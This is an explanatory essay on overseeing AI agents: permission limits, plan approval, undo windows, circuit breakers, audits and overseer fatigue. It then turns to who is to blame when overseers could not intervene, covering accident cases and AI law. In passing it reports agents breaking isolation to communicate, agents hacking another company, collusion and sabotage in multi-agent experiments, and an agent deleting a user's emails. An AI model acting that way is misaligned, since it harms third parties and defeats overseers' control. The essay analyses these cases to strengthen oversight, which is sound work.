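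OpenAI lets its internal Codex agents reach expected network destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones, according to OpenAI's *Running Codex safely*. Limits can also leave people with fewer decisions to make. The trade publication Forkast reports that sandboxing cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%.

A spending cap has to cover the total. If an agent can pay up to $100 at a time but make any number of payments, there is no limit on the loss. A cap of $500 a day limits the daily loss if the payment program enforces it. If the cap is only an instruction to the model, it may get lost, as Yue's instruction may have been.

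Many useful rules are hard to enforce this way. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) estimates that Claude Code's built-in controls cover 16.6% of the security rules developers write for it in plain language, and human checks suggest the true figure is lower. A permission rule can block a command or a folder, but it can't enforce "never commit secrets" because it doesn't inspect a file's contents.

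Limits that are too strict can also backfire. Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizeable minority of OpenAI's own users had allowed every command beginning with "python". Isolation can also fail. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work separately had managed to communicate.

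A permission may also go out of date before the agent uses it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trade that waits in a queue while new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. Shajari's system attaches a version number to each authorisation and checks it again just before the trade goes through. If the limit has changed, the system rejects the old authorisation. It has been tested only in simulated trading.

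In *Fences, not Sandboxes*, Yegge (2026) rejects this whole approach and wants AIs to be governed by laws instead of contained by programs. Yegge runs 50 to 60 agents, mostly to build a video game, so this experience comes mainly from one project where mistakes are unlikely to harm many other people. Laws also depend on the agent choosing to follow them, while withholding a password restricts the agent regardless of what it chooses.

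### Approving a plan instead of its steps

A person who approves a plan decides on the approach and gives the agent authority over the steps. That one decision can cover an hour's work, and she makes it before the work starts. Users also reject plans far more often than individual actions. But the agent may depart from the plan, and the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed tended to assume that it wouldn't.

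A program could enforce the plan by turning it into temporary permissions. Suppose the developer approves a plan for the agent repairing the online shop to edit three files, run the payment tests and correct 40 orders. The program could ask the developer again if the agent tries to edit a fourth file or correct a 41st order. An explicit plan might also reduce the classifier's most common mistake, because the classifier would have to infer less about what "clean up" allows.

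This works less well if the agent still has to find the bug. Under a vague plan it could do almost anything, and under a precise one it would have to ask for approval again after every discovery. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together. The developer can then judge related changes as a whole, though only after the agent has made them.

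### Delay and undo

Delaying an agent's action, or keeping a way to reverse it, gives a person more time to overrule the agent, even if it may act without her approval. Version control lets people reverse changes to code, but only if the changes were recorded. Claude's classifier therefore now receives information about any unrecorded changes in a project before it evaluates a command that could discard them.

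The time allowed should depend on how quickly people notice mistakes. Suppose they take two days on average, and an unnoticed mistake is equally likely to come to light at any moment. The share they notice within w days is

1 − e^(−w/2)

If the database kept deleted records for one day, people would notice 39% of wrongful deletions in time to restore them, and keeping records for seven days would raise that to 97%. But some mistakes stay hidden much longer, such as the loss of a file that nobody opens until the annual audit.

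Emails can't be unsent, so the program could wait ten minutes before sending them, but this helps only if someone checks the queue. Backups don't help if the agent can delete them, so they need a password it doesn't have. Mistakes also get harder to reverse as other people act on them. If the agent sets the wrong prices on Monday, restoring the old ones on Friday doesn't cancel the orders customers placed in between.

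### Automatic stops

Some harm builds up too fast for a person to notice and undo. On August 1, 2012, the US trading firm Knight Capital began using new software that it had failed to install on one of its eight order-routing servers. The software reused an old setting, which activated an obsolete function on that server. The function kept sending orders because it didn't detect that the market had already filled them. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) found in its 2013 order that the system made more than 4 million trades in about 45 minutes while processing 212 customer orders. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $170,000 a second.

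Before the market opened, the system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which spread the fault to those servers. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions eventually reached about $6.65 billion, so at the average rate they would have passed the limit within a second.

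Stock markets use automatic stops called circuit breakers. If the S&P 500 share index falls 7% from the previous day's close, US exchanges normally halt trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall ends trading for the day. These programs have the authority to stop the market, which gives people time to work out what is wrong. Even a short pause can help. During the crash of May 6, 2010, trading in a major futures contract stopped automatically for five seconds. According to the joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, selling pressure then eased and prices stabilised.

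The wrong threshold can make matters worse. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading after a 5% fall and closed the market after 7%. The breaker closed the market on two of its first four days, and regulators then suspended the breaker. One common explanation is that investors rushed to sell before the next halt.

The limits on blocked actions in Claude Code and Codex are circuit breakers too. If Claude's classifier blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session of 5,000 harmless actions will produce 20 blocks on average, enough to bring back manual approval even though nothing is wrong. Under OpenAI's limit of ten denials in 50 reviews, denials don't accumulate over a whole session, but the limit won't stop an agent that only occasionally attempts something dangerous.

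### Sampling and audit afterwards

In an audit, a person checks some of the agent's work after the agent has finished. The agent keeps full authority while it works, so an audit doesn't slow it down, but the auditor can only repair harm or keep it from happening again.

Random samples are good for measuring common problems but poor at finding rare ones. The security company Penligent describes how Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six that were part of security incidents. A random 1% sample would have had only about a 6% chance of including any of them:

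1 − 0.99⁶ ≈ 0.06

For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to sample about 39% of the runs, or 55,000. But the 1% sample would be enough to estimate the rate of a fault that affects one run in 20 to within about a percentage point.

Auditors therefore need to focus on work that is likely to be harmful. *RADAR at Meta* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how Meta approves low-risk code changes automatically and sends high-risk ones to people. The number of changes per developer had risen by 51% while reviewers' capacity had stayed the same. OpenAI uses a model to review every proposed code change. Both approaches again depend on an automated judgement that may be wrong.

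After OpenAI's agents hacked another company in July 2026, three outside investigators had six days to examine more than 70,000 messages and files and 1,300 transcripts, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). If they had divided the material and worked eight-hour days, each would have had to read about eight items a minute to finish. They concentrated on one week in July, although OpenAI had seen agents taking unexpected actions as early as May. An audit prevents further harm only if someone acts on such signs.

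### Helping the overseer stay alert

These mechanisms still leave people some decisions, so fatigue and loss of skill remain problems. Mitchell and colleagues propose adding deliberate friction to important decisions. For example, an overseer could record her own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, or state which assumption her approval rests on. They also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and practice without AI. An overseer shouldn't benefit personally from approving the work or have targets that reward speed.

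Their most useful suggestion is probably to plant known errors and see whether the overseer catches them. Whether an agent should ask her depends on her catch rate, which is hard to measure when real dangers are rare. If she catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her estimated catch rate is 60%, give or take about 14 percentage points. Planted errors also make dangerous requests more common, which may make her more willing to report one. As in Anthropic's trial, the program that plants the errors can change only the text she sees.

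Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike systems that make them rely less on AI. An overseer who knows her employer measures her review time may just wait before clicking. The proposals draw on research into other kinds of automation, so employers would need to test them on people who supervise agents.

### One researcher and dozens of agents

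In August 2026 one researcher at Anthropic directed dozens of agents as they wrote a computer-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. In 11 days they wrote 13 million lines in the programming language Lean, according to Barry Zhang, Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*. At one line a second without a break, the researcher would have needed five months to read them.

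Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* explains why people didn't need to review every step. They set the goal by writing the one-line statement of the theorem, and after that they only occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement. The agents chose how to prove it. They usually checked one another's statements before trying to prove them, which caught several false ones early. A shared graph showed which pieces were ready to work on, so agents didn't need to ask the researcher what to do next. Lean determined whether each proof was valid, and two independent programs checked the finished proof.

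In a later run, 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without direction from a researcher. Their head start included a list of intermediate statements and 47 results from the first run. Each agent worked in a sandbox without internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a second monitor reviewed all the agents' actions offline.

Mathematical proof is unusually easy to oversee because a program can check the result exactly. No comparable program can check whether an agent has improved a shop's website. Even proof checkers can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that allowed Lean to prove a contradiction.

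A valid proof also doesn't show that the agents behaved safely while producing it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports coordination failures, collusion and sabotage in experiments with groups of Claude agents. Anderson argues in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that individually safe agents may not be safe as a team.

Delegation can also make it unclear what the user authorised. When one agent starts another, the first agent's instructions take the place of the user's messages, so the second agent's task looks fully approved. Claude Code therefore checks the task before the handover, while it can still compare the task with the user's request. It also reviews the second agent's actions before returning the results, but by then it can only add a warning.

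### Sorting one agent's actions

Suppose the online shop's agent takes 10,000 actions in a week, and 720 of them go outside its sandbox, as in OpenAI's illustration. The shop sorts them by whether it can reverse them and how much harm a mistake could do. The other numbers are invented, except for the share of reviewed actions that reach a person, which roughly follows OpenAI's.

| Kind of action | Example | Number | Oversight | Decisions for the developer |
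|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, low stakes | Editing project files | 9,280 | Sandbox and version control, with changes reviewed in batches | 10 batches |
| Irreversible, low stakes | Requesting data from an approved website | 660 | Automated reviewer and a random audit | 3 denials and 30 audited actions |
| Reversible, high stakes | Changing prices in the live shop | 40 | Gradual release with an automatic stop | 2 stops |
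| Irreversible, high stakes | Emailing all customers | 20 | Permission prompt | 20 approvals |

The developer also approves five plans and answers two planted requests, which brings her total to 72 decisions. If she had to approve every action outside the sandbox, she would make 720 decisions.

She saves less time than this suggests. If she spends ten minutes on each plan, 15 on each batch, five on each denial or stop, two on each permission prompt and one on each audited action, she needs about five hours a week. Answering 720 prompts would take her 6.6 hours at 33 seconds each, the median for the consequence-based prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested. The main gain is that she is interrupted a tenth as often and spends two thirds of her time on plans and finished changes.

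If one in 100 of the most serious requests is dangerous, she will see a real dangerous request about every five weeks. With the planted requests added, she should refuse about one in ten.

The arrangement fails if the program puts an action in the wrong group. For example, a script that looks like a routine test might email every customer. The program should therefore sort actions by what they can reach, regardless of how the agent describes them. If tests can't connect to the mail server, the script will fail without sending anything. The agent will then have to request access, and the developer will see a permission prompt.

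## Who is responsible when the person in charge could not have intervened?

The online shop's developer makes 72 decisions a week about an agent that takes 10,000 actions. She has no chance to stop a seriously harmful action she never sees, but the shop may still have named her as the person in charge of the agent. Whether she should answer for the harm depends on what she was allowed to do and what she was able to do.

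### When ability, authority and responsibility don't match

The rule that nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability, comes from research on automated driving. Under the same rule, whoever had more control should carry more responsibility. A machine can't be held to account, so its share goes to the people and companies that built or deployed it.

Suppose the shop's agent also changes prices overnight, and an engineer is on call to supervise it. The rule can fail in several ways.

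| Mismatch | What it looks like at the shop |
|---|---|
| Responsibility without authority | The engineer must answer for wrong prices, but only her manager may stop the agent |
| Authority without ability | She may stop the agent, but customers buy at the wrong price before she can read the alert |
| Ability without authority | She sees the mistake and knows how to fix it, but the system refuses her command |
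| Control without responsibility | The agent's developer determines how it interprets "clear old stock", but the contract leaves all losses with the shop |

The rule is hard to apply because ability can change within seconds, while contracts and job descriptions assign responsibility months in advance. Designers also break it knowingly. HAVEit, a European project, built prototype cars that could take over in an emergency when the driver was too slow to react. The driver could override the car even then, because the law at the time required it.

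### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest operator may be blamed despite having had little control. This protects the system's reputation at the operator's expense, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off emergency cooling pumps because they thought there was too much water in the system. The control room had no direct indicator of the level in a crucial tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had ignored repeated trouble with the filters where the accident began. Early headlines nevertheless blamed human error. A presidential commission found systemic problems but still wrote that the equipment was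 good enough to have kept the accident minor.

Certification rules can build in this kind of blame. Elish explains that an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the handover then goes wrong, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed.

Operators don't always get the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine gave massive overdoses in six known accidents while its display indicated to the technician that it had not delivered the dose, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish points out that the accidents became public almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to software. She expects moral crumple zones mainly immediately after a well-publicised accident.

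Her paper is about public perceptions of blame, particularly in the US, and does not cover legal liability. But two of the accidents it discusses, at Tempe and over the Atlantic, later led to criminal convictions, so they offer a rough test of whether courts follow the same pattern.

### Tempe: the operator's guilty plea

In March 2019, a year after Uber's test car killed a pedestrian, an Arizona prosecutor decided there was no basis for charging the company. The prosecutor's letter (Polk, 2019) returned the case to the local prosecutor's office, which had given it up because of its earlier working relationship with Uber. Polk also recommended an expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat "would or should have seen" that night, and when.

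Prosecutors later charged the operator with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). The prosecutor told the judge that the operator had "one job and one job only", which was to watch the road. Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

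This looks partly like a moral crumple zone, since the only person convicted was the one nearest to the crash, although Uber's software had also failed. But the operator had more control than the term implies. She was supposed to keep watch without waiting for an alarm, and the NTSB thought she would probably have had time to respond if she had done so.

It is less clear that one person could have stayed attentive, shift after shift, in a car that usually drove itself correctly. The vigilance experiments are a good reason for forgiving a wandering mind, but a weaker one for forgiving watching television. The authorities said the operator was streaming a talent show. Her lawyers said the show was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging program on another phone. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury decided which account was right, or whether Uber had given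 her a job that people can do reliably.

### Flight 447: the companies' convictions

The pilots of Air France 447 died in the crash, and the criminal case was against Airbus and Air France. In April 2023 a French court acquitted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. The court found some imprudence but no certain causal link to the accident, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026).

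Prosecutors appealed, and the appeal court heard the case from September 29 to November 27, 2025. On May 21, 2026, it convicted both companies and fined each €225,000, the maximum, according to a summary by the Cour d'appel de Paris (2026).

The faults listed in the Cour d’appel de Paris' *Les fautes retenues* (2026) mostly concern what the pilots needed to know:

- Airbus's cockpit display did not explain the origin of the failure. The court thought a message in the first few seconds would have let the crew respond properly.
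- Airbus had not introduced a stall recovery procedure that could have helped the crew. Experts said that the aircraft was still recoverable at 35,000 feet.
- Airbus classed the failure of the speed probes as "major" when a higher rating would have allowed regulators to ground the aircraft. It was also slow to warn airlines.
- Air France had not trained its crews adequately for the situation, and had learned too little from similar incidents its own crews experienced in 2008 and 2009.

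The defence argued that the pilots' faults alone had caused the crash, which would have broken the chain of causation from the companies to the deaths. The court rejected this and held that the companies' negligence had contributed indirectly but certainly. In effect, although the pilots had full authority over the aircraft, the court held the companies responsible for failing to give them the ability to use that authority.

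The ruling shows that blame doesn't have to stay with the nearest operator, but it came almost 17 years after the crash. Each company's fine comes to less than €1,000 for each person who died. Both companies said they would appeal to the Court of Cassation, which reviews questions of law. Airbus (2026) stressed in its statement *AF447 Flight* that the conviction contradicted both the 2023 acquittal and a 2019 decision by investigating judges to dismiss the case. Courts disagreed about causation even after a long investigation, so a company can't easily predict what it will have to answer for.

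### What the EU will require

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act sets requirements for human oversight before anything has gone wrong. Companies that provide high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, according to the text in INNOQ's *Article 14*. The design must enable overseers to understand what the system can and can't do, and to monitor it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces further requirements. Overseers must be able to:

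- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt.

Another article requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules cover much of what an overseer needs, but they don't specify how much time she must have to intervene. A stop button could formally meet the requirement even if the system usually did its damage before anyone could press it.

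The duty concerning automation bias is also weak because training doesn't reliably prevent the bias, so an overseer may know about it and still follow bad advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an overseer who has to clear 200 cases in a morning will probably rely on the machine even if its manual clearly warns her about the bias.

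Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems intended for listed uses in eight areas, such as education and the administration of justice. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that most AI agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk. The agent repairing the online shop is probably exempt, while one that ranks job applicants would generally be covered. Gardhouse and colleagues also think the Act's approach to oversight is poorly suited to agents meant to work largely without people.

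The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that came into force on July 27 that year postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* lists the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into products.

### Can a duty to oversee do harm?

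Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do what the policies expect. He also thought the policies could do harm by legitimising flawed algorithms. An agency can answer criticism by pointing out that a person reviews every decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

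Suppose an algorithm would wrongly stop 100 people's benefits each month, and caseworkers who review its decisions catch 20 of the mistakes. Their review is useful, but 80 people still wrongly lose their benefits. The harm Green describes occurs if the agency would not have adopted the algorithm without the review and treats the review as if it caught every mistake.

Green proposes requiring the agency to first justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. In the example, the agency would have to defend the 80 remaining mistakes and any correct decisions that caseworkers reversed.

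This is a good answer to the objection, though it leaves regulators to choose a passing mark. A test also goes out of date when the agency updates the algorithm or doubles each caseworker's load. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which gives European regulators some basis to ask for such evidence, but it sets no minimum catch rate. The permission prompt let Anthropic's testers refuse every dangerous command they saw, and they refused 13.6%, which would be hard to call effective.

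### Human judgment in weapons

The same problem arises in military use, with less time to intervene and higher stakes. US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and US officials have said that the right level depends on the weapon and the situation.

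The phrase doesn't require a person to approve each shot. A ship's crew may have only seconds to stop an incoming missile, so a commander may exercise judgment earlier, by deciding when to switch on an automatic defence and what it may fire at. A developer does something similar by setting an agent's limits before it starts. Deciding in advance makes the commander responsible for a decision she had time to consider, rather than for a shot she couldn't have stopped.

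The directive also requires realistic testing, displays that trained operators can readily understand, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though some defensive systems under an operator's supervision are exempt. The directive is therefore more demanding than its best-known phrase suggests. But even if a weapon passed its tests, people could still disagree about whether the operator had exercised enough judgment.

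No comparable international rules exist yet. On November 21, 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing some, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text. The governments haven't decided whether it will be legally binding, and the US had proposed a slower process leading to a non-binding agreement.

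### Making the developer liable

Lawmakers could also make the developer pay, whether or not anyone was supervising the agent. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If an agent hacked another company, for example, that company could seek damages from the agent's developer without showing that a supervisor should have stopped the agent.

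This fits the principle that responsibility should follow control, because the developer trains the model and can change how it behaves. It would also give developers a financial reason to make agents safer. But a business that deploys an agent controls what the agent can access, and the business might take less care if someone else paid for the damage. The focus on third parties may also exclude people harmed by their own agents, such as Yue, who lost her emails.

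Much would depend on which actions count as unintended. If a user's approval at a permission prompt made an action intended, developers would have a reason to add prompts that nobody reads. The user would then become the moral crumple zone, and the record of her clicks would be evidence against her.

### Which rules test the ability to intervene?

The rules for aircraft, cars and nuclear plants differ widely in how much they check before relying on a person.

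| Rule | Person or company it relies on | Check on the ability to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| US rule on the pilot in command | Pilot | None in the rule itself |
| Article 14 | Overseer | Requires understanding and a way to stop the system, but sets no response time or catch rate |
| Directive 3000.09 | Commander and operator | Requires realistic tests and usable controls, but doesn't define enough judgment |
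| UN Regulation No. 157 | Driver | The car must monitor whether she is available, normally give her ten seconds, and stop if she doesn't respond |
| British nuclear guidance | Plant operator | The owner must show that she has time to detect, diagnose and correct the fault |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developer | None, because liability for harm to third parties doesn't depend on an overseer |

The pilot rule mainly assigns responsibility to a person, although separate rules cover her training and the aircraft's controls. The car and nuclear rules test most directly whether the person in charge can intervene, and the nuclear guidance puts the burden of proof on the plant's owner. Under that standard, the online shop would have to show that its developer could notice, understand and stop a harmful command in time. It couldn't show this for a command that deletes customer records in half a second,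 so it would have to either hold the command until she approved it and show that she catches bad ones, or stop counting her as a safeguard.
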